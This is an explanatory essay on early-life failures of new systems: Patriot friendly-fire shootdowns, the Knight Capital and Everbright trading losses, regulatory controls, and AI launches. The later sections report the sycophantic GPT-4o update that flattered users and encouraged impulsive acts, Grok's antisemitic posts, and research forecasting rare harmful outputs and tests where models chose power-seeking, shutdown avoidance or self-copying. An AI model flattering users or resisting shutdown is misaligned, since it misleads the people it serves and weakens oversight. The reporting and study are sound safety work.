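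Hawley describes the result as automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. Kahn and colleagues distinguish between failing to act because the system gave no warning and following the system when it is wrong. They place the Patriot shootdowns in the second category, and add that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so an operator had to approve the mistaken engagement. Requiring approval did not help when the operator had little reason to disagree with the software.

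Hawley had warned about these problems before the shootdowns, in an unpublished paper he began in 1992. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. This makes his explanation harder to dismiss as hindsight, though Hawley himself is the one reporting that his warning proved right. He says researchers can predict the kinds of error people will make with such systems, but are very poor at predicting how many errors there will be or when they will happen.

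Automation bias seems to explain the Tornado shootdown less completely than the F/A-18 one. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado saw what appeared to be a missile heading towards them, received no IFF reply and had very little time, so even a sceptical crew might have fired. To reject the software's classification, they needed information that their battery could not receive. The Ministry of Defence thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped.

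Training people to rely more on their own judgement does not remove the risk either. Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, a similar system whose operators learn to question the equipment and make more decisions themselves. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships, reported a military aircraft descending.

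### What changed afterwards

After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing at anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile lands. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

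The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted to repair the IFF system, create safe return corridors for aircraft and give Patriot's operators more control. It also called for training with "unbriefed surprises", according to Hawley and Mares.

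The Army wrote new Patriot software to correct many of the problems seen in Iraq. It also tried out a larger command post, so that engagements would no longer depend on two people in a van. Neither remedy worked well at first. Hawley's team watched a unit prepare for a trial of the new software in 2005 and 2006 and found that the unit was completing its training events without reaching the required performance. Hawley reports that friendly-fire shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent during the trial. The new software made the operators' job harder, and the Army's evaluators concluded that it demanded more of them than the Army's training standard prepared them for.

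Ten years later, Hawley thought the remedies had partly worked. To him, the most important change was that the Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong. Training included situations like those in Iraq, and instructors taught operators how to check a classification. But the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and operators still changed jobs before they became truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when the tests departed from the script.

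More recent friendly-fire reports do not make clear whether Patriot has improved. A Ukrainian F-16 crashed during a Russian attack on 26 August 2024, killing its pilot. The Kyiv Independent (2024) relayed a New York Times report in which two unnamed US military officials called Patriot fire an unlikely cause. EurAsian Times' *Patriot Missile Shot Down Ukraine's F-16 Fighter Jet* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Patriot may have hit the jet, possibly because Ukraine's batteries lacked Link 16, a network for sharing a live picture of the airspace. Neither account establishes the cause, but if the second is right, the failure resembles the lack of shared awareness in 2003.

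Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* summarises later reporting that suggests a Kuwaiti fighter, not a ground battery, was responsible, though Air Data News notes that neither military has publicly confirmed this. The latest US loss was an F-16 downed by another American aircraft on 4 December 2026, according to *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026).

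The closest recent parallel is from December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that Navy investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, much like the problems investigators found behind the Patriot shootdowns.

### How early these failures were

Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot batteries destroyed friendly aircraft, which is the source of the most often cited figure, 18%. Eleven engagements are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If each engagement had the same independent chance of hitting a friendly aircraft, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2% to 52%.

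The percentage also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If US batteries had engaged 90 enemy missiles instead of nine, the same two shootdowns would have made up about 2% of engagements, with no change in the danger to pilots. The number of coalition flights is a better measure of pilots' exposure. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, with a 95% interval from roughly one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. None of these figures shows whether the failure rate was falling.

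Both shootdowns came in the first 14 days of a 30-day period. If the risk had been constant, there would have been about a 22% chance of both falling in those days. This calculation assumes that the batteries were free to fire for all 30 days, but the Air Force withdrew their authority to fire after the second shootdown, and they launched nothing more during the war. The lack of later shootdowns therefore isn't evidence that the crews or the software had improved.

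Some of the problems that led to the Tornado shootdown were typical of the first days of a deployment. The battery's missing communications equipment would presumably have arrived, making it easier for the crew to get the missing IFF codes. Jalote and Murphy described a similar pattern among new software users, whose setup problems stopped once they had the right drivers. Other problems would have lasted until someone corrected them, including the overly broad missile criteria and the poor performance of encrypted IFF, which the Army had known about for years.

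One part of the system, the PAC-3 interceptor, was new. Hawley says a PAC-3 hit the F/A-18, and PAC-3s saw only limited use in the war, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. But the battery had launched the missile at a false track before its seeker played any role, so the missile's newness does not explain why the battery fired.

The order to keep launchers on standby is a better candidate. Commanders had introduced it to prevent another mistaken launch, at most ten days before the F/A-18 was lost, so crews had little time to learn how it worked with the rest of the system. If Hawley's account is right, the officer in charge did not know, or forgot, that returning a launcher to ready in automatic mode would make it fire.

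## How new trading code caused large losses before people could stop it

The crew that shot down the Tornado had at most about a minute to reject the software's mistake. Automated trading software can repeat a mistake thousands of times in a minute, so it may do most of its damage before anyone understands what is wrong.

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trading. The most detailed account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

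### The code that Knight left on its servers

Knight's order router, SMARS, received orders from other parts of the firm's trading platform and filled each one by sending one or more smaller orders to exchanges. The SEC calls the incoming orders parent orders and the outgoing ones child orders.

An old function of SMARS called Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that they had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code without retesting Power Peg. If Power Peg had run after that change, it would have kept sending child orders even after they had filled the parent order.

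This defect caused no failures for seven years because nothing triggered it. On 3 July 2012, the SEC approved a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new code to handle these orders, intending it to replace Power Peg. The firm also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. The effect of a flagged order therefore depended on which code a server was running.

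| Code on the server | Ordinary order | Order with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Handled normally | Power Peg sends child orders without stopping |
| New | Handled normally | Handled correctly under the new programme |

Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers each day. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody did. The SEC thought a double-check could have prevented the incident.

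### What happened on 1 August

Some customers sent orders for the new programme before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From 8:01, these orders caused one of Knight's internal systems to send staff 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened.

After the opening, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's platform recorded that the parent orders were full but did not pass this on to SMARS. Over 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. In 37 of these stocks, Knight accounted for more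 than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring program did not display the limits or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades behind the growing position were coming from.

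If the position grew at an even pace, it passed $2 million in the first second. An automatic stop at that level might have kept the loss to about $140,000, if losses were proportional to the size of the position. People watching a screen could not have reacted that quickly, even if they had understood what they saw.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Flagged orders then triggered the old Power Peg code on those servers too, and the losses grew faster. The SEC does not say when staff removed the code, so it is hard to estimate how much of the $460 million loss the removal caused.

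Rolling back new code is a reasonable first response to a sudden failure, and it usually works because the old version was running acceptably the day before. Knight's rollback was unsafe because the old code now received flagged orders, which it had not been receiving on 31 July. To make the rollback safe, Knight would have had to stop those orders first or disconnect SMARS altogether.

### Staged installation without staged exposure

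Knight installed the new code gradually, and the first servers had it for up to three trading days before the exchange's programme began. Customers had no reason to send orders for the programme before it existed, so those days only tested whether the new code disturbed ordinary trading. When the programme began on 1 August, flagged orders could reach all eight servers at once, so the gradual installation had not made exposure to those orders gradual.

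Spreading a few flagged orders across all eight servers would have been a better test. If each order had an equal chance of going to any server, there would have been a 93% chance that at least one of 20 orders reached the server Knight had failed to update. Admitting flagged orders to one updated server at a time would not have helped much, because each updated server would have worked and Knight would have become more confident with every stage until orders reached the one it had missed.

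The orders before the opening were nearly such a trial, by accident. They produced an error message that named the function at fault while Knight still had time to act, but no person or automatic rule was in place to check the results.

Even a small trial would have needed limits on both the orders SMARS received and the orders it sent. Knight lost about $2.2 million for every parent order that reached Power Peg, so a trial of 20 orders could have been very expensive. The SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. A rule that stopped SMARS when child orders added up to more shares than their parent order would have caught this defect almost at once, even if no one knew Power Peg still existed.

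Knight had already had a warning from a smaller failure in October 2011, when one trading desk kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test after the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist, but it did not consider whether other systems could also send large numbers of mistaken orders.

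### Everbright Securities and the resend button

The defect behind Knight's loss was seven years old. A year after that loss, Everbright Securities, a state-controlled Chinese broker, had a similar accident with a new system. China's securities regulator found that Everbright had started designing the system only in June 2013 and had used it for fewer than 15 trading days before it failed on 16 August, according to *Error costs Everbright millions* (Chen, 2013).

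The system looked for small differences between the price of an investment fund and the combined price of the shares the fund held. When the fund was more expensive, a trader could use the program to buy the whole basket of shares, exchange it for units of the fund and sell the units. The trades had to be fast because such differences disappear quickly.

Ouyang, a finance professor at Peking University, writes in *光大乌龙指* ("Everbright's fat finger") that a trader wanted to resend part of an order that morning and asked a programmer how the resend function worked. The programmer pressed the button to demonstrate. The instruction should have bought 24 individual stocks, but the program called the wrong function and tried to buy 24 complete baskets, each worth about 1 billion yuan. The trader was authorised to spend 80 million yuan, but the program failed to enforce that limit and sent 26,082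 orders in two seconds.

The regulator put the orders at 23.4 billion yuan, of which 7.27 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) went through, according to a statement quoted in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*. The main Shanghai share index rose almost 6% within two minutes. Ouyang says traders hurried to cancel the remaining orders once they saw the trades on their monitors. They may have had to cut the power to do so, judging by the headline of Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013).

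The exchange's own controls did not stop the orders. In the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on "Incident of Everbright Securities" on August 16*, officials explained that the exchange's computers accepted every order because each had an acceptable price and size. A limit on the size of each order can't catch thousands of orders that are acceptable individually but too large in total. Everbright needed a working limit on the total, but its strategy desk had never been part of the firm's risk control system.

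Everbright had also put the resend function into use without testing it, according to Ouyang. The trader had to ask how it worked, so it had probably had little or no real use either. Everbright had traded with the other functions for two or three weeks, but that gave it almost no information about this one. If the trader had first needed to resend an order a year later, the same defect could have caused the same failure in a system that everyone by then considered mature.

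The regulator initially blamed design flaws and ruled out human error, according to Yiu's *Everbright system fault to blame for Shanghai trading chaos*. Ouyang mostly blames people, particularly the managers who let the desk trade outside the firm's risk controls. These explanations are compatible, since the managers' decision left nothing to contain the flaws. Everbright then made its position worse by selling fund units and index futures before it told the public what had happened. The regulator fined it 523 million yuan and banned it indefinitely from trading on its own account, according to CNN's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013).

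### Large trading errors without a new system

Some of the best-known trading accidents had little to do with new software. The Shanghai exchange's list of foreign cases includes a 2005 typing error by a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan, who meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares for 1 yen each. Ouyang notes that it was the shares' first day of trading and that the mistake cost Mizuho 40 billion yen. The exchange also mentions the trouble on Facebook's first day on Nasdaq in May 2012. The SEC later attributed Nasdaq's violations to design limitations in its systems and weak procedures.

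The list also includes the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. A US fund company used a trading program to sell $4.1 billion of stock index futures in a short time. The Dow Jones index fell by as much as 9.2% within minutes, then recovered to end the day about 3% down. The exchange classes the crash as an error in the size of an order and Ouyang attributes it to a faulty trading algorithm, but neither blames a recent release.

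On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London tried to sell $58 million of shares but typed the value into the field for the number of units, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. This created an order for $444 billion. A pop-up window listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning the system allowed. Blocks that traders could not override stopped $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm meant to sell it in small pieces over the rest of the day.

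The trader noticed and cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what had reached the algorithm, and it lost $48 million. The loss was much smaller than Knight's partly because the algorithm was designed to trade slowly and automatic controls suspended 242 of the individual orders while it was running. The monitoring teams contributed very little. One did not pass on 284 alerts, and another sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

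Citigroup's New York desk had used an absolute limit on the total value of such an order since 2013, but the London desk had none. The FCA also criticised the firm for loosening another control when markets became volatile at the start of the COVID pandemic and never properly reviewing it. That change contributed to the failure about two years later, so a search limited to software released in the previous week would have missed it.

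### How often system changes cause incidents

The Shanghai exchange points out that trading mistakes happen every day and only the large and influential ones attract attention. A list of famous cases is therefore weak evidence of how risky a launch is. Suppose six of ten famous trading disasters followed a software change. That would be one disaster per 100 changes if firms had made 600 changes, but one per million if they had made 6 million. Estimating the risk requires counting the successful launches too, and those rarely make the news.

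The FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) provides some of the missing figures. It examined more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to their live systems in 2019, across banking and insurance as well as trading.

| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
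| Emergency changes | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

The average of 1.6% is approximate because the FCA gives 13,767 incidents in one place and nearly 20,000 in another. If firms made a million changes, the rate would be between 1.4% and 2%. Either way, the great majority of changes caused no incident. But the average firm made 35,000 changes that year, which would have caused around 560 incidents, including about 80 that customers noticed.

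Changes caused a minority of incidents. The FCA attributes 17% of the nearly 1,000 material incidents that firms reported in 2019 to changes. Changes by outside suppliers add about 4 percentage points if the FCA's categories do not overlap. In the sample firms, changes caused 7.4% of the incidents that customers noticed and 24% of those that firms rated as highly severe. Failed changes may be so prominent among famous cases partly because they cause a larger share of severe incidents than of incidents in general.

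A firm that makes 35,000 changes a year makes nearly 100 a day, so almost every failure will happen within hours of some change, even if that change didn't cause it. To find out whether failures really cluster after changes, investigators have to establish what caused each failure, as the SEC did for Knight, and how long after the change it happened. The FCA's published figures support the claim that changes are risky, but they don't include this timing, so they can't be used to plot the failure rate against time since the last change.

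The FCA also found that firms releasing smaller changes more often had better results. This is some evidence for gradual release, though not very strong, because those firms also tended to have newer technology and more automated deployment. Also, if a firm splits one release into ten changes and still has one incident, its incident rate per change falls by 90% with no benefit to its customers. The FCA's measure of success also accounted for the severity and length of incidents, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Firms that did more of their development by "DevOps" methods, which are meant to make releases faster and more frequent, had slightly higher failure rates, but the sample was too small for the FCA to draw a conclusion.

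Committee approval doesn't seem to have been a strong safeguard. Boards of senior staff approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms they rejected none all year. Major changes were still more than twice as likely as others to cause an incident. The firms blamed the complexity of these changes and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller parts.

More recent European figures do not measure the risk of each change. The *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), from the EU's three financial supervisory authorities (the ESAs), counts 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm. A single failure at a shared supplier can appear dozens of times in that count because each affected firm reports it, and the ESAs warn that the number of incidents is not in itself an indicator of risk. In the United States, the SEC's *Form SCI* requires exchanges and similar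 bodies to report both their minor system incidents and their material system changes every quarter. The SEC therefore receives much of the data it would need to calculate a rate like the FCA's for the core of the US market.

### The EU rule on controlled deployment

EU law requires investment firms to limit a trading algorithm's exposure before they release it. Under Article 8 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must set limits in advance on:

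- the number of financial instruments that the algorithm trades
- the price, value and number of its orders
- the size of the positions that its strategy can build up
- the number of trading venues to which it sends orders

Under the regulation's introductory text, these limits should be "cautious" and the firm should monitor a newly deployed algorithm more closely. This applies even if the algorithm has already worked well on another exchange, so the Commission in effect treats it as new in each market.

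Article 8 covers only part of a staged rollout. It does not specify how low the limits should be, how long they should last or what evidence a firm needs before raising them, and it does not require a comparison with the previous version. The word "cautious" appears only in the introductory text, so a firm that chose generous limits could probably argue that it had followed the article itself.

Other articles deal more directly with speed. A firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. Its monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. The firm must also count how many times a strategy repeats, and after a set number of executions the system must switch off until a designated person turns it back on.

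At its average pace, Knight made about 7,400 trades and built up a $12 million position every five seconds, so an alert within five seconds would have arrived while the damage was still small. But Knight's staff saw the position growing at the opening and still took 45 minutes to stop the trading. Cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't reverse trades that have already gone through. The automatic switch-off fits the Power Peg defect best because it needs no human diagnosis.

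Where a firm places its limits also matters. Limits written into Knight's new code would have had no effect on the eighth server, which never received that code. To stop that server's orders, limits would have needed to apply at the last point before orders left the firm, where the SEC found Knight's controls inadequate.

Knight was already subject to a US rule that required automatic limits on its total financial exposure. Before the rule took effect in July 2011, Knight's staff reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but it did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under that rule, an official said brokers must ask what would happen if any component of any of their systems malfunctioned.

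In Europe, national supervisors have applied the requirements on testing and order limits differently. In February, ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, issued non-binding guidance to make their approaches more consistent. Firms must test an algorithm before deploying it and again after any material change. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, reports that ESMA counts any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour as material. Moving Power Peg's counter in 2005 would have met that definition, but a firm that had stopped using Power Peg two years earlier might not have thought to test it.

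## How AI models fail soon after launch

Most modern AI models, including the language models behind chatbots, learn their behavior from large amounts of data, whereas a trading algorithm follows rules that programmers wrote. After training a model, engineers find out how it behaves mainly by giving it inputs and examining the outputs. Users supply far more inputs after launch than engineers can try beforehand, and some are unlike anything in the tests, so failures that never appeared in testing can show up within hours.

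The best-known examples involve chatbots, but a list of chatbot failures leaves out the launches that went well. Medical devices provide better evidence because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records both the AI devices it clears for sale and the ones that manufacturers later recall.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched FDA clearance records with recall records in November 2024. Of the 950 AI devices the FDA had cleared, 60 had been recalled at least once. Those 60 devices had 182 recalls in total, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement. Manufacturers began 79 of the 182 recalls (43.4%) within 12 months of clearance.

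That percentage could exaggerate how strongly recalls cluster early, because many of the devices were new in 2024 and had not had time for a late recall, and because one device could account for many recalls. The study's survival figures avoid both problems, since the researchers counted only each device's first recall and, at each age, included only devices that had been on the market that long.

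| Period after clearance | Devices with no recall by the end of it | First recalls per year, among devices without one |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| Second and third years | 93.5% | 1.6% |
| Fourth and fifth years | 91.8% | 0.9% |

The yearly rates in the last column are calculated from the survival figures. Over the second and third years, for example, the share of devices without a recall fell from 96.6% to 93.5%, a loss of 3.2% of the remaining devices, or about 1.6% a year. In the fourth and fifth years, the rate was roughly a quarter of the first-year rate.

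This is some of the clearest evidence of early failure in AI products, but it has several weaknesses. Devices cleared in 2024 count toward the first-year figure but not the later ones, so if recent devices are riskier than older ones, the rate would appear to fall with age even if no device improved. Manufacturers can also repair established devices with software updates that they don't label as recalls, and Lee and colleagues excluded these updates. Finally, 27 of the recalls were for physical or biochemical hazards, which probably had little to do with AI.

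The study measures age in calendar time since clearance, because the recall records don't include how often hospitals used each device. If few hospitals had bought a device in its first year, its early failure rate per patient could have been much higher than the table suggests. Recalls also come some time after failures, since someone has to notice the problem and the manufacturer has to decide to act.

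Lee and colleagues say the share of recalls that happen in the first year is about double the share for all devices cleared through the same FDA pathway. The comparison figure comes from a study of devices from 2008 to 2017. Those devices probably had more time to be recalled late, so the real difference may be smaller.

Most AI devices reach the market through that pathway, known as 510(k), which requires a manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but doesn't require a trial on patients. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the study, told MedTech Dive that missing validation was one of the most important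 drivers of the recalls.

This explanation makes sense, because validation on real patients' data tests a device under something close to its operating conditions before it goes on sale. But the result is a correlation, and manufacturers that pay for clinical studies may be more careful in other ways. Recalls were even more strongly associated with publicly traded companies, which made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch quickly. Or public companies may sell more units, which would give each defect more chances to cause a failure that someone reports. The study doesn't include the sales figures needed to tell these explanations apart.

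### What changes at launch

A model can pass its tests and then fail in use for several reasons. For each, the table shows whether a larger test of the same kind would help, and what would probably happen to the failure rate if the developer did nothing.

| What differs after launch | Would more test inputs of the same kind reveal the failure? | Failure rate without repairs |
|---|---|---|
| There are far more inputs | Yes, with enough of them | Steady |
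| Users supply inputs unlike those in the tests | No | Follows changes in what users ask for |
| Hostile users search for weaknesses | Rarely, because they adapt to the model | Rises as they share what works |
| The developer has changed the model or its instructions | Only if the tests measure the behaviour that changed | Jumps at the change and stays there |

None of these by itself makes the model fail less often as it gets older. Users may learn to avoid some failures, as the buyers in Jalote and Murphy's study apparently did, but in the major chatbot cases below, failures became less common because the developer intervened.

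### Why the worst case gets worse with scale

Unlike conventional software, a language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same query can produce 9,999 harmless answers and one harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a particular behaviour the elicitation probability. A test that collects one answer per query will usually miss a behaviour with a low elicitation probability.

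Developers typically test with hundreds or thousands of queries, but a popular model receives billions a day. Suppose every query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions. A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem. At a billion queries a day, the first failure would come within a minute or two of launch on average, and there would be about 1,000 a day after that. The failure rate per query is the same in testing, at launch and a year later, but the failure appears just after launch because that is when the number of queries jumps.

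Real queries vary in risk, and the highest risk among them tends to rise as a model receives more queries, just as the tallest of 10,000 people is usually taller than the tallest of 100. If developers could forecast this rise, they could fix a model before launch even if every answer in their test was harmless.

Jones and colleagues' method starts by estimating the elicitation probability of each test query, for example by collecting many answers to it. They then take the ten highest and extrapolate using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They assume that the highest values follow a common pattern called a Gumbel tail, in which

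−log Q(n) = C·n^(−k)

where the ten riskiest queries determine the constants C and k. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −log Q(n) by the same fraction.

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The values of −log₁₀ Q(n) are then 6 and 4, so the fraction is 4/6, or two-thirds. The last two rows of the table are forecasts.

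| Number of queries, n | −log Q(n) | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

A developer who collected one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers. But a hostile user who found the riskiest of 100,000 queries and sent it 200 times would have a 97% chance of getting the harmful answer.

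To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which are now several generations old. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had another model write 100,000 queries asking how to make it. Using as few as 100 queries, they forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecast with the true value. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence.

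The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries, instead of only the ten riskiest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. But many of the probabilities were so small that even a huge relative error made little practical difference.

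A smaller experiment, closer to real use, measured how often Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers contained a key piece of the instructions, whatever the wording. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also tested multiple-choice questions in which one option was for the model to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of only 0.05. But the average error was 0.14 on questions where no test prompt had made the bad choice more likely than not, and those are the cases where a developer would most need a forecast.

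The method accounts only for growth in the number of queries. The test queries and the later ones came from the same source, and the later set was at most 1,000 times as large, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from earlier use or a small trial, so that they resemble what users will send. They acknowledge that people may use a new model in new ways and that attackers adapt their queries to each model. A forecast based on past queries would not account for either change.

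### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on real users before launch but missed a serious problem because it was measuring the wrong thing. It began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

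By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and on Monday began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The cause lay in training. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes in the update together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

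The combined update also scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve launches measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update.

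The A/B test was a kind of canary release, and a larger one might well have missed the sycophancy too. It relied heavily on users' approval, which the new reward signal had partly trained the model to win. Testing on ten times as many users would have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the update, but wouldn't have shown that it was bad for them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. But nobody had turned that section into a test that could stop a launch.

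OpenAI says that people had also begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year earlier. Flattery does more damage when someone asks for this kind of advice, such as whether to leave a marriage, than when they want help formatting a spreadsheet.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the update became less sycophantic between Thursday and Sunday. The failure counts as early because the company noticed it and withdrew the update within days. If nobody had complained, the model would probably have kept flattering users at about the same rate for months.

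### Changes to the instructions and code around a model

A developer can cause similar trouble without retraining the model. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic released the model Opus 4.7 and added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its program for writing software with Claude models. To keep the model's answers short, the instruction limited text between steps to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that staff had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no decline in the evaluations they ran.

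Users reported that work quality had dropped. Engineers then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April, four days after launch. The drop was the same for the previous model, Opus 4.6, so the new model had not caused it. Someone who knew only that complaints followed the launch of Opus 4.7 could easily have blamed the new model.

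Anthropic had introduced a different defect on 26 March, in a change meant to save computation when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. The program was supposed to discard the model's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. To find the bug, a tester would have had to leave a session idle for over an hour and then keep working in it. Users did this routinely, but Anthropic took 15 days to release a fix.

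The bug was harder to find because Anthropic had also reduced the model's default reasoning effort on 4 March, a change it reversed on 7 April. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline, and Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Opus 4.6 had been in Claude Code since February, and for most of this period only the software around it changed, so the system's age is better measured from the last change to the system as a whole than from the model's release.

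In July 2025, an xAI code update accidentally restored old instructions for how its chatbot Grok should handle posts on the social network X. Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The incident closely resembled Knight Capital's, in which a new release also brought dangerous old code, Power Peg, back into use.

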